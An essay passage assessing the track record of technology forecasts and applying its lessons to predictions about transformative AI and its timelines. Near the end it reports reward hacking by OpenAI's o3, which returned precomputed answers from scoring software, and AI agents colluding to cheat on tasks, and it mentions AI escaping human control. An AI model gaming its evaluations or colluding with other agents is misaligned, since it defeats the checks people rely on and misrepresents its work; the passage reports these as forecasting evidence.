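### Structural and detailed predictions

If success means being right about direction and not wrong about size, five of the eight structural forecasts and two of the four detailed ones succeeded. That difference is too small to be meaningful with so few cases. All four detailed forecasts got the direction right, but that alone means little, because Kennedy's did so with a figure more than twice the actual one.

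Comparing forecasts by the same person is fairer because it removes differences in skill and information. In four such cases, the structural prediction was right but the details were wrong. Wells correctly predicted that London would spread out but was badly wrong about Berlin's population. Frisch and Peierls were right that an atomic bomb was possible but wrong about how much uranium it needed. Brodie was right about retaliation but wrong about the power of later bombs. Licklider and Taylor foresaw online communities but were wrong about when they would come.

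Some of this advantage arises only because a vaguer claim fits more possible futures, but Wells, Brodie and Henderson each contradicted something that informed people believed.

The forecast that electricity would scatter industry was just as structural and bold, but it largely failed. This was probably because it was based on the removal of a constraint, which gives people new options but doesn't show whether they will use them. Baran made the same kind of argument when he predicted that cheap communication would make big cities uneconomic, and so did Barlow about national borders.

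Brodie argued from the weakness of defences and Simon from the length of the day, both constraints that remained. Wells argued from a constraint that faster vehicles had loosened, but also from one that remained, the hour people would spend travelling, and he gave reasons why they would want to live further out. Structural predictions seem to do best when they rest on a constraint that remains, or when the forecaster can say what people will want to do with a new freedom. This rule is drawn from the same cases it explains, so it needs testing on others.

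Detailed predictions about devices can also be more accurate than structural predictions about effects. Baran was right about online shopping and banking but wrong about cities. This fits Wise's finding that forecasters predict technologies better than their effects.

### Few actors and many

Five of the twelve forecasts depended mainly on a small number of companies or governments: those of Pinchot, Henderson, Brodie, the Franck committee and Kennedy. Four of these five succeeded, compared with three of the seven that depended on large numbers of people or firms. If the number of actors made no difference, the first group would still do at least this much better by chance about one time in four.

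The hypothesis works better if it is about the number of possible responses instead of the number of people. Millions of people decided where to live around London, but travel time limited their choices and they mostly chose separately, so Wells could predict the general pattern. The effect of washing machines was harder to predict because a housewife who got one could rest, take a job, stop paying a laundress or wash the sheets twice as often.

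*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety hazards, describes a similar pattern. Regulators have done fairly well with new technologies that cause harm through familiar flows of material or energy, because a pollutant's chemistry stays the same even if the machine emitting it is new. They have had more trouble when the harm depends on how people react, especially if the technology has many uses, as smartphones do.

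When a technology becomes more efficient, people may use it more, and the size of this rebound varies greatly. The article reports that people drive more when their cars use less fuel, which cancels up to a third of the saving. If cars needed 20 per cent less fuel per mile, total fuel use would still fall by at least about 13 per cent. In American laundry, by contrast, the whole saving in time disappeared. Forecasters who allow for rebound therefore still have to estimate how much of the benefit it will cancel.

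Forecasts that depend on only a few actors can also fail. Kennedy's forecast concerned perhaps twenty governments, but it was hard to judge how many of them wanted a bomb. When few people decide, one unusual decision can change the outcome, as Petrov's might have in 1983. The best nuclear forecasts also looked only a short way ahead, which may explain as much of their success as the small number of actors does.

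### What forecasters held fixed

All five failures in the table fit the idea that forecasters change one thing and hold the rest of society fixed. Kropotkin did not allow for the lifts and subways that would help cities grow. Edison assumed standards of cleanliness would stay the same. The Atomic Energy Commission did not expect people to use energy more efficiently, and Kennedy's figures implied that later countries would want the bomb as much as the early nuclear powers had. Barlow treated the early internet's software, which did not identify users, as permanent.

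But the successful forecasters also assumed that some things would stay the same. Brodie assumed that defences would not improve enough to protect cities, and Wells assumed that people would still limit their travel to an hour. Every forecaster has to make some assumption of this kind, so this hypothesis can explain any failure after the event. To use it in advance, we need to specify what will change. In these cases, physical limits and the length of the day stayed the same, while prices, laws, habits and standards often changed, sometimes because of the new technology.

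A technology can also take so long to develop that the problem it was meant to solve has gone by the time it is ready. Trott, Ortt and Van Der Duin, in *Failed technology management*, call the failure to foresee this "future technology myopia". Rural electrification was a partial example. Some supporters hoped it would draw people back to the countryside, but tractors were replacing farm workers by the time it arrived.

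Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a change will never slow down. *What we got wrong*, by the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), quotes a 1983 article that extended the recent rise in paid work among American wives aged 25 to 44. At that pace, they would have matched married men's rate of 97.1 per cent in fifteen years. According to the institute, married women's participation levelled off at about 60 per cent in the early 1990s.

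### Why effects escape forecasters

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why people so often fail to foresee what an invention will do even after they know it works. One reason is that early versions are crude. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft was impractical because it thought one would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one pound for existing engines. Within a year, the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

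An invention's usefulness may also depend on other inventions that do not exist yet. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to the telephone business. The laser became important to that business only when engineers could make suitable glass fibres. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, carried 40,000. To foresee this, the lawyers would have needed to imagine both inventions working together. Forecasters who expected electricity to bring dispersal faced the same difficulty, because dispersal also depended on the truck.

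People also tend to see a new technology as an addition to an old one. In the 1830s, many thought railways would carry goods to and from canals in places where the land did not suit canals. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages where wires could not go, such as between ships and the shore. David Sarnoff, who had far less technical knowledge, imagined it bringing music and news into every home.

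Rosenberg calls new technologies "building blocks" because their effects depend on what people later build with them. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) explains why this makes distant forecasts so hard. Engineers combine existing components into new ones, which they can then combine again. If they start with 10 components and can join any two, there are 45 possible pairs. If five of those pairs prove useful, engineers will have 15 components and 105 possible pairs in the next round. But to predict that round, a forecaster must first guess which five pairs will work, and there are more than 1.2 million possible sets of five.

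This explains well why detailed predictions fail, but it does not rule out structural ones. Rosenberg made one himself in 1996. Like David, he reasoned from the slow electrification of factories, and he suggested that the great economic benefits of computers might still lie ahead. American productivity growth had just begun to speed up. He called his evidence "anecdotal", and because he deliberately chose inventions that became important, it cannot show how often people expect too much of inventions that fail.

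For a Dutch government report, *De invloed van de informatiemaatschappij op verkeer en vervoer* (1997), Frank Geels and Wim Smit compared old forecasts of how information technology would affect traffic with what had happened. The forecasts often promised too much. In a later article, *Failed technology futures* (2000), they argued that sweeping early promises are a normal part of technological development because expectations help to shape it. In *Lessons and pitfalls from failed technology futures* (2000), they added that such expectations guide firms, government investment and buyers.

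An inventor who makes only modest claims may therefore never get the money to test them. If so, early forecasts will tend to be too optimistic even when nobody is lying, and later ones will become more realistic as people gain experience with the technology. According to the same chapter, people make a different mistake about established technologies, expecting them to keep developing along their current path forever.

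### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this ignorance makes harm hard to prevent. In his view, when a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

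Fitting a $100 safety device to every American vehicle would have cost about $46 million in 1910 and $10.8 billion in 1970, ignoring inflation. The device would also have saved more lives in 1970, so the expense alone is not the problem. By then, suburbs, jobs and whole industries depended on the car as it was, which made it harder to change.

Collingridge himself used the car as an example, according to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). He thought that in 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but could not have anticipated air pollution, leaded petrol or the social effects. He was right about lead, which petrol did not yet contain. The complaint that reached Parliament in 1906 was that cars raised dust on country roads and damaged farms (Hansard, 1906). But Wells had written about fumes and traffic jams in 1901,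 so people in 1908 could foresee some of the harms, though not how large they would become.

Croy objects more generally that prediction comes in degrees. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars. Croy also found a gap in Collingridge's remedy, which was to choose technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. This flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to pay for it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. He seems right about this, though a rough estimate may often be enough.

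There may also be a period when people can already see a harm and still do something about it. When Cincinnati rejected speed limiters in 1923, road deaths were obvious and the United States had about 15 million vehicles, compared with more than 100 million in 1970. The city did not reject the limiters out of ignorance, and the motor trade's opposition probably mattered more than the cost of the devices.

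In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose testing people's reactions to simulated technologies before the real ones arrive. They cite the old advice that a good science-fiction story should "predict not the automobile but the traffic jam". In their studies of driverless cars, people wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they preferred ones that put passengers first. An experiment can reveal a conflict like this early, but it is much less likely to reveal effects like traffic jams, which appear only after millions of people have bought cars and rearranged their lives around them. Rahwan and his co-authors accept that effects on things like land use are hard to study this way.

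### Unpredicted effects and unrecognised warnings

People who discuss failed foresight often confuse the failure to predict an effect with the failure to tell a correct prediction from false alarms. More research may reveal effects that nobody has imagined, but it will not necessarily help people choose between warnings they have already heard.

In 1912 Edison predicted a wider role for women, and Bellamy's *Looking Backward* gave women jobs in its version of the year 2000. Later futurists may have ignored these predictions, but the EUISS article is wrong to say that no futurist anticipated women's role in the labour force.

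The four histories mostly show warnings and forecasts that people failed to recognise. Somebody predicted the suburbs, the power monopoly, the nuclear arms race, the loss of privacy and the narrowing of online groups. The effects that hardly anyone predicted usually depended on unknown science, as smog did, or on arrangements that did not exist yet, such as free online services that sell advertisers access to their users. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also lists damage to the ozone layer among the harms whose mechanism scientists discovered only after the product was in wide use.

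The important test is whether an informed person could have picked out the correct prediction at the time. An informed person could have done so for the American nuclear monopoly, because scientists almost unanimously expected it to be short.

US officials tried and failed to establish early on whether leaded petrol was harmful. In 1925, the year of Henderson's warning, the Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined about 250 drivers and garage workers. It reported in early 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer and wider use might give a different result. Only many years of use could show whether it would, and by then nearly every driver was using leaded petrol.

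Other experts were just as confident as Henderson but were wrong. Snow forecast nuclear explosions, and in the late 1960s the biologist Paul Ehrlich was sure that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve to death. The EUISS article attributes Ehrlich's error to his failure to allow for changes in behaviour.

Suppose experts issue 50 warnings and five are correct. A careful reviewer accepts four of the correct warnings (80 per cent) and nine of the false ones (20 per cent). The review raises the share of correct warnings from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent, but a government that acted on every accepted warning would still respond to more than twice as many false alarms as real dangers, and would miss one real danger. Whether acting on the accepted warnings is worthwhile depends on how much the precautions cost and how much harm they prevent.

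## What the record implies for forecasts about transformative AI

Confident forecasts about AI differ by decades, and governments and companies have to choose which to plan for. Past forecasts about electricity, the car, nuclear weapons and the internet can help them choose, but only where AI resembles those technologies in whatever made the forecasts succeed or fail.

### What people expect

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not mean that AI is unimportant. In a World Bank conference talk with the same title, Narayanan divided the process into four stages. First, researchers develop a capability, such as a language model.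 Companies then build it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users learn what they can do with the product, and finally people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages will stay slow even if models keep improving fast.

In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI's social effects three to five years ahead were "anyone's guess", because people's reactions matter as much as the technology. They would prefer governments to prepare to respond quickly to surprises rather than rely on forecasts. They also decline to say what might follow the world of advanced AI they describe. They argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, people could usefully have thought about an industrial society, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

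Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors expect much faster change. In their scenario *AI 2027*, also from April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming early in 2027. It then automates its AI research, and by the end of the year it has a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. On the podcast episode AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland accepted that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thought it useful to work out a specific story even if that story is unlikely.

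William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, made a less detailed case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argued that AI could soon do so much research that a century of technological progress would fit into less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagined the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. By the same arithmetic, electric motors would have taken under four years, instead of 36, to supply half of American factory power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can already name many of the problems such a period would bring, including AI systems that escape human control, new weapons, small groups seizing power, and the question of what people owe to digital minds.

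Other people doubt that anyone can say much about the world after superhuman AI, for reasons close to Vinge's. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), an article about Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet in its subheading. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in December 2026 that it was hard to have strong intuitions about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he still predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. He also wanted governments to limit how far AI surpasses people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

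Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026 that the singularity had begun. In the speech, which he published in *Import AI 477* (2026), he quoted Vinge on discarding our models, then forecast that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years. So neither he nor Altman treats the future as wholly unknowable. The main disagreement is about how soon forecasts will stop being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will happen only after a long period of gradual change, whereas Altman thinks it could happen soon unless governments slow AI down.

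### How the forecasts moved in 2026

Narayanan added a condition to his view. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their account would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan told machine-learning researchers that the account was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improving AI, made future effects very different from past ones. He still thought that no achievement in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition makes his forecast less likely to be wrong but also less informative, because Kokotajlo predicts that AI will improve itself.

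In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that progress on things they could measure had run at about 65 per cent of the speed their scenario predicted. They used this to correct the scenario's dates. January 2027 was 21 months after the scenario's publication, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32, so events they had expected then would come around December 2027. Events from the end of the scenario's 2027 would come in about May 2029.

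Progress on individual measures varied widely around the average. The forecasters had expected the best score on a test of programming to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue ran at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. By August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised their estimate of the overall speed to between 70 and 90 per cent.

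They also described a simple way to estimate when AI will automate programming. It uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a software engineer, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months. He thought that once uplift reached 20, a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. To reach that level, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months. This gives a date of May 2028.

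The answer depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows well. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 on average, which gives a date of about September 2027. A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks this is too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 gives about April 2030. All these dates also assume that the doubling will continue, much as the 1983 forecast assumed that American wives' paid work would keep rising.

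Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of extrapolating gave him almost the same date. Their agreement is weaker support for that date than it seems, because he chose the numbers for all three. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have unconsciously favoured what they already believed.

Other forecasters also changed their minds. FutureSearch, a company that had helped to date the original scenario but expected slower progress, moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031 in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later he interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google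 DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute had polled a wider panel in April and May and published the results in June. Its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave a median date of 2047, three years earlier than the experts' median.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI better at coding than the best engineer at a leading AI company | March 2027 |
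| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | AI that a leading company would keep in preference to all its programmers | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| FutureSearch | April 2026 | AI better at coding than the best engineer at a leading AI company | 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this comes by 2100 | 2050 |
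| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

Some of this spread arises because the milestones differ, since coding is one occupation and the Institute's question covers every mainly non-physical occupation. But forecasters also disagree about whether automated AI research would speed up everything else. Erdil thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that within three years AI could keep making itself much better without more computers or more real-world data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent.

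### When the technology does some of the adapting

In the earlier cases, people did the work of adapting to the technology. Engineers redesigned machine tools around the electric motor, housewives decided how often to wash the sheets, and officials decided where to build roads. AI could do some of this work itself, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records or redesigning a factory around new machines. If so, the delay before it is widely used could be shorter.

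How much AI would shorten the lag depends on what caused it. Suppose design and learning accounted for a third of the 36 years that electric motors took, and the rest was spent building power stations and waiting for old equipment to wear out. If AI had made design and learning ten times as fast, those 12 years would have shrunk to 1.2, but the total would still have been about 25 years. The one-third share is only a guess, but even if it were two thirds, the lag would have been more than 14 years. To get close to the tenfold compression that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, AI would have to speed up construction and investment too.

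Unlike the earlier technologies, AI can also do research on itself. An electric motor could help build the next motor but not design it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites a METR assessment that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks nearly twice as fast as before. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Even so, a doubled rate is much slower than the tenfold rate needed for a century of progress in ten years.

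Forecasts based on human incentives may become less reliable if AI systems make important decisions. Brodie could assume that leaders did not want to lose their cities, and Pinchot could assume that power company owners wanted profits. To predict what AI systems will decide, forecasters will need to know the systems' aims, which, as Bostrom acknowledged, may not be the ones their builders intended. For now, companies and governments still decide what to build and release. Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted that a leading company would keep a dangerous model to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, to about 40 organisations.

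In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson, one of Vinge's critics, made the fullest attempt to work out what kind of society a technology would produce. He assumed that engineers would learn to scan a human brain and run it as software before anyone built human-level AI by other means. Each copy, or "em", would have the skills and wishes of the original person, so Hanson could apply ordinary economics to ems.

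Hanson predicted that competition would push wages down towards the cost of running an em, a software emulation of a human brain. If a company can copy ems cheaply and each copy costs $2 an hour to run, an em that asks for $5 will lose the job to one that accepts $3, and the wage will fall towards $2. Humans in the same jobs could earn no more than that, so they would have to live on investments. Hanson also predicted that most ems would be copies of a few hundred highly productive people, that they would crowd into a few dense cities, and that the economy might double every month or so.

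So far Hanson's premise has failed, because today's most capable systems learned mainly from text and other data, not brain scans. His argument about wages still applies to any worker that a company can copy cheaply, unless customers insist on a human. But many of his other predictions assumed that ems would want what people want, which a trained AI system may not.

AI might also improve forecasting itself. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting political events such as elections. They think such teams, using simple software, already forecast nearly as well as the available information allows. Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, replied that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good at forecasting as possible. *AI is not normal technology*, a later critique, also disputes the prediction. Even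 a much better forecaster could not, as Popper argued, state a discovery before making it.

### Limits outside the computer

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI cannot remove most of the obstacles to using it, such as laws, contracts, buildings and habits. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

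They also distinguish between offering people a tool and getting them to use it for serious work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

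Some of these obstacles were smaller than they looked. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the software began choosing the reasoning model for its users, and use of such models rose sharply. People did not need years to adapt because the company could make the choice for them. The doctors' figures are better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor because a doctor who relies on a wrong diagnosis can lose a lawsuit.

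Unreliability also slows adoption. According to Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors recommended measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent, it will do so about 90 per cent of the time. A modest improvement in per-step reliability can therefore make a useless agent useful, so adoption could be slow for years and then suddenly fast.

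Driverless cars had a similarly slow start. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how Waymo prepared for more than ten years before opening a fully driverless taxi service to the public. The service began in suburbs of Phoenix with new roads and sunny weather. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads.

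Mathematics has changed much faster. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, and nobody needs a building, a licence or a customer to use one.

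This difference suggests that AI should change work fastest where a computer can check the result and no one has to approve or build anything, and more slowly where mistakes can injure people or the work needs new equipment. The prediction fits mathematics, driverless cars and medicine, but it is also based on those cases, so they cannot count as a test.

Software is a harder case because programs are easy to check but the companies that use them are hard to reorganise. In a discussion that O'Reilly published, a supporter of the "normal technology" view expected developers to write new programs on the spot for each client, but thought this would take decades. Clark, whose company, Anthropic, sells AI that writes code, said that one person can now write software for anything they can imagine, and that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four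 years. Both could be right, because writing more code is a first-order effect, like a faster washing machine, and does not show how quickly other firms will reorganise around it.

### Grading some early forecasts of AI

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected the United States to restrict exports of AI chips to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, so he got the direction right but expected slower progress. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could take the 2021 forecast for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

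Kokotajlo's social forecasts did worse than his technical ones. He predicted that AI propaganda would become very effective and that the internet would split into separate ideological territories. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he has conceded that his predictions about social effects were, overall, not even right about direction. This matches what Wise and Arb's graders found for earlier forecasters. His case may not be representative, however, because he is famous for technical predictions that came true, and nobody has graded all the other AI scenarios from 2021.

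*AI 2027* has had similar results so far. Its most impressive prediction was that training an AI to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws in April 2026, and Anthropic's testers attributed its hacking skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Kokotajlo and his co-authors were right about the direction and mechanism, and early by only a few months. Their biggest error was about how much public attention AI would get, as measured by one survey. They also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and Lifland and colleagues see no sign that it has.

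FutureSearch also found some political parallels, but these are less convincing because a reader who already knows the news can match it to many parts of a long story. For example, officials in the scenario push out individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. In 2026 the Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused certain military uses of its models, and a judge blocked the order.

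Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a much narrower forecast in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. By 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI programs for radiology, but hospitals were short of radiologists, training programmes were offering a record number of places, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton said that year that he had been talking only about image analysis, and had been wrong on timing but not on direction.

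He was right that AI would get good at reading scans. But his advice also depended on how much of a radiologist's job is reading scans and on how many scans doctors order. One study found that radiologists spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If software did all of that and everything else stayed the same, each radiologist could handle 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6, times as many patients. Hospitals would still need just as many radiologists if demand also grew about 1.6 times. Cheaper and faster scans could cause some of that growth, as washing machines led to more washing.

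A more successful forecast from 2016 gave no date. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues warned that AI systems trained to score well on a measurable stand-in for what people want may find ways to score well without doing what people want. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might stop looking. They thought the problem could get worse as systems and their surroundings became more complex.

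In 2025 METR gave OpenAI's model o3 a set of AI research tasks, and it tried to cheat in about 30 per cent of its attempts. On one task, to make a program faster, it found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026) describes groups of AI agents that cooperated to cheat on their tasks in the summer of 2026. Amodei and his colleagues correctly forecast the direction and mechanism, but the forecast was not very bold, because economists had known for decades that people exploit badly chosen targets, and programmers had already seen software do the same. The bolder claim was that more capable systems would still do it, since a smarter system might have been expected to understand what its users really wanted and therefore to do that. Understanding was evidently not enough for o3, which answered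 no all ten times METR asked whether such behaviour was what the user had intended.

### Who forecast AI progress well

The 2.3 per cent forecast about the mathematical Olympiad comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. AI experts put the chance of a gold medal at 8.6 per cent, which was better but still low. The participants also forecast how AI systems would score on three tests by mid-2025. Superforecasters assigned probabilities of 7 to 20 per cent to the scores that AI actually reached, and the experts assigned 21 to 44 per cent.

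All four results depended on the same rapid progress in language models, so they are not four separate failures. But they do suggest that the superforecasters' habit of expecting little change made their AI forecasts worse. That habit works well for questions about borders or nuclear states, which usually change little. Over the whole tournament, which covered many subjects besides AI, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Institute also found no clear link between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about long-run danger, so the results do not show who is right about AI takeover.

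A later survey suggests that forecasters should not always expect faster progress. At the end of 2024, its participants made predictions for the end of 2025. They expected a score of 88 per cent on a leading programming test, and the result was 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the main AI companies by a factor of about two. One participant, who made both mistakes, noted in Planned Obsolescence that they are the reverse of the usual view, which is that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI advises forecasters as a whole not to change their views much in response to the overshoot.

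### Using forecasts of AI

A useful forecast about AI should say how the effect will come about. "AI will replace radiologists" rests on several unstated claims about what software can do, how much of the job that covers, who is legally responsible for mistakes, and whether more people will want scans. Once a forecaster has written these down, other people can check each one as evidence arrives. The forecaster may still miss something important, as Kropotkin did when he left out the truck.

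A forecast's direction and its date also need to be judged separately. Williams thinks the best arguments for scepticism show at most that believers in superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale. That seems fair. Kokotajlo's forecast date for automated programming, for example, moved more than two years later during 2025 and most of the way back in 2026, while the direction stayed the same. But being right about direction is a low standard, and not enough for some decisions. Training a radiologist takes about ten years, so a medical school has to know roughly when AI will change the job.

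Forecasters should then ask how people will respond to the first effect. People may use more of a service when it gets cheaper, demand a law against it, or do work themselves that they used to pay others to do. The historical record doesn't show how to predict which response will occur, but it is a reason to doubt any forecast that includes none of them. Forecasts about AI also have to consider what the systems themselves might do, and past cases offer little help with that.

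When the date is uncertain, it helps to look for plans that work reasonably well across several outcomes. Suppose a shortage of radiologists would do five times as much harm as a surplus. If *p* is the chance that AI will replace them in time, stopping their training makes sense only if *p* is greater than 5 × (1 − *p*), or about 83 per cent. Someone who thought Hinton had a 70 per cent chance of being right should still have kept the training places open.

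The same kind of calculation shows which disagreements about probability should change a decision. A precaution that would prevent a loss twenty times its cost if a very fast transformation came is worth taking at any probability above 5 per cent, so both Erdil and Kokotajlo should want it. If the loss were only two and a half times the cost, the threshold would be 40 per cent, and only Kokotajlo should want it. According to Patel, the two men agreed that in either case the world needs a plan. Narayanan and Kapoor have also looked for policies that they and the *AI 2027* team can both support, and they consider this more important than agreeing about the future.

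Resilience is attractive because governments can correct many mistakes after they appear, but they could not correct a permanent loss of control over AI. Some choices also rule out others. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called the least bad plan it knew of. A country that slows its AI companies to gain time for safety cannot also get the full benefits of moving fast, so it has to judge how likely each future is, even with forecasts as poor as these.
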